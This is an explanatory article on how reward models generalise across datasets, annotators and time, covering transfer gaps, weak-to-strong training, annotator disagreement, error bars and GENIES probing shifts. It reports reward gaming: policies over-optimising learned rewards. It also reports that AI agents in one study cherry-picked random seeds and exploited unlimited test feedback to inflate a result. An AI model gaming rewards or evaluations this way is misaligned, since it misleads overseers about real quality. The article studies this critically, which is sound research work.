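# How well reward models generalise across contexts and over time

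## What a reward model is and what it is asked to generalise to

A reward model scores answers to prompts, and each score is meant to predict how much people would prefer that answer. It is usually a language model adapted for the purpose. Training a chatbot requires judging far more answers than people could read, so people judge a sample, developers fit a reward model to those judgments, and the reward model scores the rest. The judgments come from particular people, on particular tasks, at a particular time. A reward model generalises well if its scores still match what people want when the tasks or the people are different, or when a year has passed.

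### Fitting scores to comparisons

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which an annotator has marked as better. The annotator can be a hired rater, an expert or another AI system. Comparisons are popular because they are easier to give than marks out of ten. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater who can't tell whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still know which of two answers is safer or more accurate.

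The choice of answer pairs limits what a reward model can learn. Developers can sample both answers from the model they are training, take one from an older version, or have people write them. Zhao notes that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse habits of format and refusal but little about subtle differences in truthfulness. If the two answers are nearly alike, the labels get noisy and expensive.

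The usual way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The rule is:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Suppose one answer scores 3 and the other 2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will prefer the first answer 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

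Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices likely. For each pair, with y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other answer, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. The gradient on the scores is almost three times as large in the second case. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss.

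The standard test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Random guessing would get 50%. Calibration, meaning whether answers given a 73% chance of being preferred are preferred 73% of the time, needs a separate test because accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores.

### Why scores for different prompts are not comparable

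The loss contains only differences between two scores for the same prompt. Add any amount c(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and it cancels:

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

When a reward model is trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, adding a constant to the scores of all answers to that prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. So if an answer about cookery scores 5 and an answer about tax scores 2, the training gives no basis for concluding that the cookery answer is better.

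The offsets can be large. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes how an Amazon team turned a raw language model into an assistant, reports one reward model's scores on several public preference datasets. The rejected answers in Arena Human Preference averaged 12.08, while the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, which are much shorter, averaged −4.23. The answers themselves also differ between the two datasets, so the gap is not all offset, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much of it is. Chang and colleagues warn against ranking the datasets by these scores.

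An offset shared by all answers to a prompt doesn't affect which of them scores highest, but it can affect which answers are kept when filtering a large pool of answers to many prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this by keeping the top-scoring 30% of a pool of rated answers, then repeating the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of separate reference answers to the same prompt. The subtraction preserves every ranking within a prompt, and it should have helped if the offsets were pure noise. Instead, the average helpfulness of the selected answers fell for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The three trained on pairwise preferences lost 0.15 to 0.33 points.

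So raw scores carry some information across prompts, even though the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't require it. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) also found that a simple linear predictor, given only the prompt, explained roughly half the variation in the average score a language model's answers would earn. They speculate that training on many prompts with only a few answers each may push a reward model towards a single scale. Anyone comparing scores across prompts has to check that the comparison works for their reward model and data.

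### Where developers use the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which means drawing N answers from a language model, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. In training, the language model, called the policy in this setting, produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. Developers also use the scores to compare finished models and to filter training data.

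Reward models are one of several sources of reward. When a task has a definite solution, as in much of mathematics and coding, a program can check the answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that developers increasingly write rubrics for open-ended tasks, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model checks one by one and combines into a score. A learned reward model covers the remaining qualities, which people recognise but nobody has managed to write down.

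Rufus-Air uses all of these. Programs compare mathematical answers with known solutions and run code against tests. For instruction following, each prompt comes with a rubric. Python functions check what they can, and a language model checks the rest. The learned reward model, an open one called Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, is used in the last of eight stages to make answers concise, helpful and harmless. Chang and colleagues put it last because a policy can game a learned reward more easily than a test suite, and a late, short stage gives it less time to do so. The stage raised the policy's win rate, as judged by another language model, from 83% to 89% on a set of hard prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing.

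When the team tried prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, the reward model had trouble scoring them reliably, and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and instruction following. The team also ruled out instruction-following and agentic prompts because the reward model could not reliably assess complex constraints. They settled on the simpler HH-RLHF prompts. Fitting the task to what the reward model could score was a sensible engineering choice, but it also shows that the model's range is limited.

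### Explicit, implicit and generative reward models

An explicit reward model adds one output layer to a language model. The language model converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation of the text. The added layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score.

An implicit reward model has no added layer. It falls out of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without building a separate reward model first. The derivation starts from the usual goal of policy training: earn a high reward, but pay a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from a starting model π_ref. Zhao shows that the policy which does best at this has a known form:

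π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is a free offset, as described above, and drops out of every comparison. The rest goes into the Bradley–Terry loss, and training on that loss adjusts the policy directly. The trained policy also serves as a reward model, scoring an answer by how much training has raised or lowered its probability. If training doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of another, their scores differ by β log 4. With β at 0.1, the difference is 0.14, which gives a predicted preference of about 53% for the first answer.

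*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of that name but left open how a policy trained with it generalises compared with one that learns from an explicit reward. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that implicit and explicit reward models rank unfamiliar answers differently even when they share the same starting model, data and loss.

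A generative reward model writes out its judgment. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) receives a conversation and two candidate replies, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the reward model compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and outputs its confidence that the new answer wins. Razin and colleagues describe a simpler version, which asks a language model whether an answer is good and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. These models still learn from preferences. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), for example, trained its reward model on human preference data, so that model also depends on who made the judgments, what they judged and when.

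### The shifts a reward model may meet

A reward model's source data is the preference data it learned from, and its target data is the different data that someone tests it on. A distribution shift is any difference between the source data and the data the model receives in testing or use. Six kinds of shift come up repeatedly.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The prompts | A reward model learned from summaries of forum posts. It now scores answers to tax questions. |
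| The answers | The source pairs held short, plain replies. The new replies to the same prompts are long, with headings and tables. |
| The annotators or their standards | Hired raters chose the friendlier explanation. The users are now doctors, who want doses and contraindications. |
| The policy, after training on the reward model's own scores | Raters tended to choose detailed answers, so the policy now pads every answer. |
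| The length of the interaction | Annotators judged single replies. The reward model now scores a forty-turn tutoring session in which every reply is good and the pupil never gets to try a problem. |
| The date | Two years ago users wanted every step explained. The same users now want only the result. |

These shifts often happen together. A product launch in a new country can bring new prompts and new users in the same week. The shift in the policy row is unusual because the reward model's own scores cause it. Training pushes the policy towards answers that score highly, including those that score highly by mistake. Past some point the score keeps rising while real quality does not, which is called over-optimisation.

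*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) shows that a reward model's average error on the policy's answers is at most C × ε. Here ε is the model's root-mean-square error on its source data, and C measures how far the policy's prompts and answers have moved from that data. C is at most the product of one factor for prompts and one for answers, each of which equals 1 when there is no shift.

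In a hypothetical case, suppose the prompts stay fixed but the policy ends up giving only answers that made up one in a hundred of the source answers to each prompt, in the same proportions as before. The answer factor is then 10. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, a source error of 0.05 allows an average error of up to 0.5 on the policy's answers. This is a worst case, and real errors may be much smaller, but it shows how a reward model can look accurate on its source data and still mislead a policy whose answers have shifted away from that data.

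The bound also assumes a single true reward that never changes. This can hold for the rows on prompts, answers, policy and length, but it fails when annotators change their standards and can fail as time passes.

### Bad labels, bad extrapolation and outdated standards

*Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, distinguishes two obstacles to reward modelling. Label error occurs when the limits of human judgment lead an annotator to mark the wrong answer as better. Generalisation error occurs when the reward model itself generalises incorrectly from its labels to cases they did not cover.

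A medical question might have two answers, one of which leaves out a vital warning. If a hurried annotator prefers that answer because it is shorter, the label is wrong. Generalisation error can occur even when every label is correct. If the answers with warnings were also the longer ones, a reward model may learn to reward length instead of caution, and so favour a long answer with no warning.

Label error is the harder of the two to notice because it doesn't always look like noise. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry scores can perfectly represent a consistent inattentive habit, such as favouring concise answers or familiar formats. Suppose careful reading would put answer A ahead of answer B by 1. Hurried annotators give that difference half its weight, and their preference for brevity adds 0.8 to B's score. B then leads by 0.3, so they choose it 57% of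 the time. A reward model that reproduces this fits its data exactly and will also match new labels from the same hurried annotators. Only slower or better-informed judges can expose the mistake. Some disagreements reflect differences in what people want rather than errors, and these also limit how high accuracy can go.

A reward model can be wrong in a third way, by faithfully predicting labels that were right when annotators gave them but are now out of date, because people have changed their minds (preference drift) or the developer has changed the guidelines. This looks like a failure on unfamiliar inputs, since in both cases accuracy is lower on this year's pairs than it was on the old ones. Having today's annotators relabel the old pairs can separate the two. If they reverse many more labels than annotators at the time would have reversed on a second look, the standard has changed.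 If they mostly confirm the old labels, and the reward model fails only on new pairs, unfamiliar inputs are the more likely cause.

When inputs are unfamiliar, developers can keep the old pairs and add new ones that cover the gap, but if the standard is outdated, they have to relabel or drop the old pairs. More data of the old kind would only make the reward model better at predicting what people used to want.

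## Testing a reward model on preference data it was not trained on

A reward model can do well on held-out pairs from its own source data and badly on other pairs. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) partly explain why. They prove that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss is equivalent to minimising an average mismatch between predicted and actual preference probabilities, with each pair of answers weighted by how often it appears in the source data. Pairs that never appear have no weight, so the model's predictions on them depend on its pretraining and on how it happens to extrapolate. Finding out whether those predictions are right requires testing the model on such pairs.

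### The transfer test

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, ran such a test on six public preference datasets. The procedure is:

1. Choose the source data and the target data.
2. Train the reward model on the source data. Use no target data for training or tuning.
3. Measure pairwise accuracy on held-out source pairs and on the target test pairs.
4. Train a comparison model on the target data's own training pairs, with the same base model and the same recipe.
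5. Measure the comparison model on the same target test pairs and subtract.

The result is the transfer gap. Writing A(S → T) for the accuracy on dataset T of a model trained on dataset S:

transfer gap = A(T → T) − A(S → T)

A reward model can appear to transfer well when tested on one dataset but not on another. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HAF-RM*, trained an ordinary reward model on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. It scored 88.9% on the chat pairs in RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, but 64.0% on two other chat datasets.

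The ban on tuning is easy to break by accident. Someone who trains ten versions of a reward model and reports the one with the best target accuracy has tuned on the target data, even if no target pair was in the training set. Le and colleagues also propose a training method with a strength setting. They chose that setting using validation pairs from HelpSteer3, one of their datasets, and kept it fixed for every other dataset and model.

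Training a comparison model takes more resources than the rest of the test, but without one, the drop in accuracy from source to target can be badly misleading, as in the results below.

### Reading a transfer matrix

Three of the six datasets concern helpfulness. In Anthropic Helpful, people chose between two chatbot replies. HelpSteer3 contains graded preferences from several annotators per pair, and UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings on several criteria. Le and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each dataset's labels, known as gold labels, starting from Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested each reward model on all three datasets. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

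| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

The transfer gaps compare models within a column, where every number uses the same test pairs. On Anthropic Helpful, the model trained on that dataset scores 72.6% and the HelpSteer3 model 61.0%, a gap of 11.7 points before rounding. Comparing scores along a row mixes the transfer gap with differences in how hard the test sets are to predict. The HelpSteer3 model falls by 18.4 points from its own test set to Anthropic Helpful, but 6.7 of those points arise because Anthropic Helpful is harder to predict even for a model trained on it. A row comparison can also understate the gap. The Anthropic Helpful model loses only 1.2 points on UltraFeedback because UltraFeedback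 is easier to predict, and a model trained on UltraFeedback scores 5.8 points higher there.

Gaps also depend on direction. Moving from HelpSteer3 to UltraFeedback costs 3.8 points, and moving the other way costs 8.1.

In all three columns, the model trained on the same dataset it is tested on scores highest. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports the same for most comparisons among HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and a third dataset, Skywork. Le and colleagues repeated the exercise with Qwen3-8B and with three harmlessness datasets. Across all 24 source–target combinations, the average transfer gap was 5.2 points, with averages of about 8.4 for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. Four of the harmlessness gaps are negative, meaning that the model trained on a different dataset did better, and all four have PKU-SafeRLHF as the target. For example, a Llama model trained on another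 dataset, RAIL, scored 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, while the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 89.3%, even though PKU-SafeRLHF has more than three times as many training pairs.

The comparison model is a reference point rather than an upper limit, because it may have overfitted or its training labels may be noisier than those of the other dataset. Le and colleagues trained for the same number of epochs on every dataset and always kept the final checkpoint, which may have suited some datasets better than others.

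Anthropic Helpful has 115,396 training pairs and HelpSteer3 has 17,708, so a difference between their rows could also reflect the amount of data, as well as its content. Training on the same number of pairs from every source would show whether the gaps remain.

Even then, the cause of a gap is unclear. HelpSteer3 prompts average 565 tokens and preferred answers 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The annotators and their instructions also differ. Le and colleagues acknowledge that prompts, answers and annotation rules all change at once in their experiment, so they can't tell how much each contributes to the gap.

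It also helps to compare a transferred reward model with a baseline that uses no reward model, because a model can transfer imperfectly and still be much better than that baseline. *MASPRM* (2025) tested reward models that score the intermediate steps of a group of cooperating AI agents, and used them to guide a search for answers to maths and knowledge questions. When the models were moved to a related dataset, task accuracy was 5.8 points lower than with models trained on that dataset, but 7.6 points higher than with a search guided only by the policy's own probabilities.

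### Separating weak labels from poor transfer

Le and colleagues were mainly interested in weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a stand-in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The experiment uses three models: a small teacher that learns from gold labels and then labels new examples, a larger student that learns from the teacher's labels, and a ceiling model, the same size as the student, that learns from gold labels.

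The student could end up copying the teacher's mistakes. The hope is that the large model has already picked up a good grasp of the task in pretraining, so that even poor labels are enough to point it to the right task. Burns and colleagues measured success as the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that a student recovers is 0 if the student is no better than its teacher and 1 if it matches the ceiling. On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 students with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the gap. On the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10%. Even 10% may overstate how well the method would work on superhuman tasks, because the student has already seen many human judgments in its pretraining text and might not have seen comparable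 examples for those tasks.

In the version by Le and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model is the teacher. It learns from half of the source training pairs and labels the other half with probabilities, and an 8-billion-parameter student trains on those. With HelpSteer3 as the source, the accuracies were:

| Model | On HelpSteer3 | On Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.03 | 52.96 |
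| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 75.74 | 54.42 |
| Large model trained on HelpSteer3 gold labels | 79.34 | 60.98 |
| Large model trained on Anthropic Helpful gold labels | not applicable | 72.64 |

On Anthropic Helpful the student is 18.2 points behind the model trained there. The large model trained on HelpSteer3 gold labels sits between them, and it splits the difference into two parts:

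72.64 − 54.42 = (72.64 − 60.98) + (60.98 − 54.42)

18.22 = 11.66 + 6.56

The 11.7 points are the transfer gap, since the two models being compared both had gold labels and differ only in their training dataset. Replacing the teacher with perfect annotators of HelpSteer3 would not reduce this gap. The other 6.6 points come from the weak labels.

Weak labels account for an unusually large share of the gap in this example. Over all 24 combinations, plain weak-to-strong training left an average gap of 6.4 points, of which 5.2 came from transfer and 1.2 from the labels. Representation anchoring, the training method that Le and colleagues propose, cut the label part to 0.2 points but can't reduce the transfer part. The label part can even be negative: a student trained on weak labels for Anthropic Helpful scored 68.9% on HelpSteer3, about a point more than the large model trained on the gold labels.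 Someone who saw only a student's poor target accuracy might well blame its teacher, even though most of the gap would have been there with gold labels too.

A different problem arises when the teacher labels data unlike its own training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on clean photographs and had it label corrupted ones for a stronger student. For 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption, the student did worse than its teacher. This may happen more or less often with preferences than with images, but the risk still applies. The experiment by Le and colleagues is easier for the teacher, because both teacher and student stay on the source data until the final test.

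More recent results on gap recovery look far better and show why the ban on tuning matters. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested on a mixture of held-out pairs from those datasets and pairs from two outside benchmarks. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. A team of nine Claude agents then recovered 97% in five days.

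But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a score each time, and some of them cherry-picked random seeds. The 97% therefore measures what is achievable with feedback from the test, not transfer to unseen data. It also combines home and outside pairs, which hides any gap between them. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise.

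### How disagreement limits accuracy

The highest score in the Anthropic Helpful column is 72.6%. That could be mediocre or nearly perfect, depending on how much people disagree about which response in each pair is better.

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Two people picked at random agree if both choose A or both choose B:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A reward model has to rank one answer above the other, even when people disagree about which is better. Suppose people split 80–20 on every pair in a test set, and each pair is labelled by one randomly chosen person. Picking the more popular answer matches the label 80% of the time on average, and picking the other matches it 20% of the time, so no model's expected accuracy can exceed 80%. A model that always picks the more popular answer still agrees with people more often than they agree with each other, since two randomly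 chosen people would agree only 68% of the time.

An agreement rate only gives a range for the ceiling, the highest accuracy a model could reach. If people are instead unanimous on 36% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, two of them still agree 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), but the best possible model also gets only 68%. An agreement rate of 68% is consistent with any ceiling between 68% and 80%, and narrowing that range takes several labels per pair.

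The accuracy ceiling also depends on the number of annotators. If three people vote on an 80–20 pair, the majority label is A 89.6% of the time, so the ceiling for that pair rises from 80% to that level. A dataset with several annotators per pair can therefore give higher accuracies than one with a single annotator, even when the underlying preferences are the same. Removing tied pairs, as Le and colleagues did, probably raises the ceiling too, because people tend to be divided on those pairs.

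Some disagreement comes from a single person's ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator had rated in PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. In 136 of 683 cases (20%), the annotator's scores conflicted by 15 points or more. A reward model that perfectly predicted each annotator's settled opinion would still get some of those labels wrong.

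In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) estimated the limit on seven datasets by training a full reward model on each, excluding questions with objectively correct answers. The models scored 0.766 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Models with 8 billion parameters did about as well as those with 3 billion. This would be expected if the labels were the limiting factor, but both sizes may have missed some signal.

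The transfer gap partly avoids this problem, since both of its accuracies use the same labels and have the same ceiling. But disagreement among annotators still shrinks the gap. If annotators split 80–20 on every pair, a model that picks the majority's answer on a share q of the pairs has an expected accuracy of 0.2 + 0.6q. Two models that differ by 10 points in how often they pick the majority's answer will then differ by only 6 points in measured accuracy. So a 4-point gap on a dataset with this much disagreement may reflect a bigger failure than a 5-point gap on one where annotators agree.

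### Sampling error, and ratios that explode

A test set is a sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different accuracy. For accuracy a on n independent pairs, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as:

standard error = √(a(1 − a) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy. The reward model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 79.3% on that dataset's 915 test pairs, with a standard error of 1.3 points and an interval of plus or minus 2.6 points. It scores 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful's 2,332 test pairs, with a standard error of 1.0 point and an interval of plus or minus 2.0 points. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 1 point around an accuracy of 70% would take about 8,100 pairs.

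Le and colleagues report standard deviations of less than 0.8 points for their accuracies. These come from three training runs with different random seeds, all scored on the same test pairs, so they leave out sampling error and understate the total uncertainty.

If the sampling errors of the two accuracies are simply combined, the transfer gap between them has a larger error than either accuracy alone. The 11.7-point gap on Anthropic Helpful then has an error of plus or minus 2.7 points, so it is clearly real. The smallest gap in the table, 3.8 points on UltraFeedback's 1,728 pairs, has an error of plus or minus 2.9 points and is only just distinguishable from zero.

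Both models scored the same pairs, however, and Miller recommends comparing their results pair by pair. Each pair gets +1 if only the comparison model got it right, −1 if only the source-trained model did, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the gap between the models, and their spread gives its standard error. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the interval around the 11.7-point gap would shrink from 2.7 to 1.9. This method requires both models' results for every pair, which papers seldom print. For a generative reward model, whose verdict can vary from run to run, averaging several runs also reduces the standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that pairing and averaging together could reduce the standard error on a 164-question test from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

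The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. If many of them share a prompt or come from the same conversation, they provide less information than the same number of independent pairs. Miller found that correcting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. Preference datasets often contain several pairs per prompt, so it's worth checking for these groups.

Ratios need the most caution. In one experiment by Le and colleagues, the source was PKU-SafeRLHF and the models came from the Qwen family. The teacher scored 87.97%, the ceiling model 88.05% and a student 89.20%. The gap recovered is then:

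(89.20 − 87.97) / (88.05 − 87.97) = 1.23 / 0.08 ≈ 15.4

The student apparently recovered 1,537% of the gap, but that gap was only 0.08 points, or one of the 1,222 test pairs. If the ceiling model had got one more pair wrong, the ratio would have been undefined, and with two more wrong it would have been about minus 1,500%. Le and colleagues warn about this and report plain differences next to the ratio. The percentage of the gap recovered is worth quoting only when the gap is several times its standard error. The 32% for Llama on HelpSteer3 is also uncertain, because the gap there is 5.3 points, with an unpaired interval of plus or minus 3.9.

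### When the two datasets have different standards

Source and target annotators often wanted different things, so a low target accuracy is not necessarily a failure. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, while the annotators of HH-RLHF and PRISM marked them down. In HH-RLHF, an answer that complied with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing was 14 points less likely to win. But on LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, refusing a request made an answer 31 points less likely to win. A reward model that had learned HH-RLHF's standard perfectly would therefore be less accurate on LMArena.

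*Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared three datasets (arena votes, PRISM and MultiPref) and found that most traits were rewarded to a similar degree in all of them. Politeness was an exception, as it helped an answer in MultiPref and PRISM but made almost no difference in the arena.

A reward model that had learned nothing useful would have an accuracy near 50%, but an accuracy clearly below that doesn't show what went wrong. For example, a model that had learned only to prefer the longer answer would be right 59% of the time on Anthropic Helpful and 34% of the time on RAIL. The drop could mean that length was a shortcut that stopped working, or that annotators judging harmlessness prefer a brief refusal to a long harmful answer. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a later test of which features the model relies on can help.

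The solution, as with labels that may be out of date, is to relabel the target pairs. Annotators judge the pairs under the source dataset's rules without seeing the original labels. Researchers then test the source-trained model against both sets of labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 target pairs and the model agrees with 610 of the original labels. The new annotators reverse 250 of them. Here are two possible outcomes:

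| | Model's accuracy on the new labels | Correct on the 750 unchanged pairs | Sides with the source rules on the 250 reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly a different standard | 74% | 550 (73%) | 190 (76%) |
| Mostly a failure to generalise | 61% | 485 (65%) | 125 (50%) |

In the first row, the model applies the source standard fairly well to new prompts and answers, but it lost marks for this on the original test. In the second row, it does badly under both sets of rules, and its accuracy is about chance where they conflict.

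Ordinary disagreement between annotators could account for all 250 reversals. If opinion on every pair split 80–20, relabelling by a different annotator would reverse 32% of the labels. So a control group has to relabel the same pairs under the target rules. Both groups also need the same number of annotators per pair, because a majority vote of three is more predictable than one person's label and would raise the model's accuracy whatever the rules were.

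Relabelling can also show how much the labelling standard matters in training. Movva and colleagues changed the labels on LMArena examples where users had voted against refusals, without changing the prompts or answers. Training on the relabelled data improved safety performance on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 37%, with no loss in overall performance.

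## Finding out which features the reward model relies on

A small transfer gap can mean that a reward model has learned either what makes an answer good or just a feature that accompanies good answers in both datasets. Suppose annotators prefer the longer answer in 70% of the source pairs and 70% of the target pairs. A model that only compares lengths scores 70% on both, and so does a comparison model that learned the same rule from the target data. The transfer gap is zero, although neither model can judge quality.

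Public benchmarks contain shortcuts, meaning surface features that predict the labels. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches a dataset for them. In one part of RewardBench 2, nine of the ten most predictive features did not depend on particular words. Most concerned length and formatting, and these predicted that an answer was rejected. In the safety part, some forms of apologetic refusal predicted the label every time they appeared.

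To expose a shortcut, the tester has to change one feature and leave the rest alone, or build pairs in which the suspect feature favours the worse answer, because more data of the same kind won't reveal it.

### GENIES: good transfer, wrong feature

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 distribution shifts, each with a source and a target dataset. Some shifts are large, such as moving from Python programming to US history or from easy puzzles to hard ones. Others test for a particular mistake, such as agreeing with the user or choosing an answer by its length. For the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-30B, an open model that Meta released in early 2023, on a few hundred pairs of answers to judge which one follows an instruction better.

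After training on Python judgments, the model scored 84% on US history questions. To put such figures in context, Clymer and colleagues define elicitation:

elicitation = accuracy on the target data / target-tuned capability

Target-tuned capability is the best accuracy the same base model reaches after training on the target data, or on a version of it without known giveaways. Elicitation is the reward model's accuracy on the target data divided by this capability, whereas the transfer gap is the difference between the two. For US history, target-tuned capability was about 97%, so elicitation was 0.84 / 0.97, or 87%. The zero point of elicitation is misleading, because random guessing would already score 52% here.

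The results on the probing shifts were very different. In a simplified example, the prompt asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but adds that a reply in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient answer. The table shows some results for models trained on one subject and then probed for a mistake.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Untrained model | Capability |
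|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 46% | 48% | 92% |
| Python | Requests for a wrong answer | 42% | 18% | 95% |
| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions with an intuitive wrong answer | 13% | 37% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | Prompts that invite the model to echo a user's mistake | 94% | 52% | 97% |

The Python model that did so well on history did worse than chance when the instruction asked for a wrong answer, because it kept favouring the right one. The last row shows that such failures did not always occur.

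The "untrained model" column comes from LLaMA-30B without fine-tuning. This model picks the answer with the higher average log-probability per token, meaning the text that is more predictable to it. Across the 69 shifts, its accuracy correlated at 0.7 with that of the fine-tuned reward model. The reward model agreed with the untrained model on 70% of target pairs, more often than it chose the correct answer (66%).

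Hard questions that both models fail on can't explain much, because capability was close to 100% on most targets and hardly correlated with transfer accuracy (less than 0.07).

The simplest remaining explanation is that predictability was a shortcut. The more predictable answer was the better one in 78% of source pairs for the large shifts and 67% for the probing shifts, so a reward model could have learned to look for it. Clymer and colleagues found two pieces of evidence against this:

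- If the shortcut explanation were right, sources where predictability works well should produce models that share more of the untrained model's mistakes. The correlation was only 0.2.
- On sources where the less predictable answer was usually right, a model using the shortcut should have learned to reverse it, and its accuracy should then have been high where the untrained model's was low. The correlation disappeared but did not turn negative.

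The second test is not conclusive, because many of those extra sources were narrow. In some, the preferred answers repeated the same words, which gave the model an easier cue than predictability. Clymer and colleagues suggest, on evidence they describe as weak, that fine-tuning instead teaches the model to rely on features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona. These features would correlate with predictability without being the same thing.

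Larger models did better on the large shifts but, on average, no better on the probing shifts. Their mistakes also overlapped more with the untrained model's mistakes.

Clymer and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with methods that read the model's internal representations. The best of these, mass mean shift, subtracts the model's average activations on bad answers from its average activations on good ones. It then picks whichever new answer lies further along the resulting direction. On the 15 most challenging shifts, they measured each method's gain by subtracting the untrained model's accuracy and then dividing by capability. Mass mean shift gained 12% and fine-tuning 4%, out of a possible 48% or so. When the methods were trained and tested on the same dataset, fine-tuning was more accurate, at 94% against 86%.

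I would not read much into mass mean shift's lead, since nearly two-thirds of it in the shift-by-shift results comes from one shift. The preferred answer is always the shorter one in that shift's source data and always the longer one in its target data. The fine-tuned model did far worse than chance on that shift, and mass mean shift did slightly better than chance. Mass mean shift was close to chance or below it on 6 of the 15 shifts.

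### Changing the prompts or the answers alone

Most of the GENIES shifts change the prompts and the answers together. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) changed them separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested a small open reward model, based on the language model DeBERTa, on pairs of English summaries. Then they machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish. The table gives averages over the three languages.

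| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

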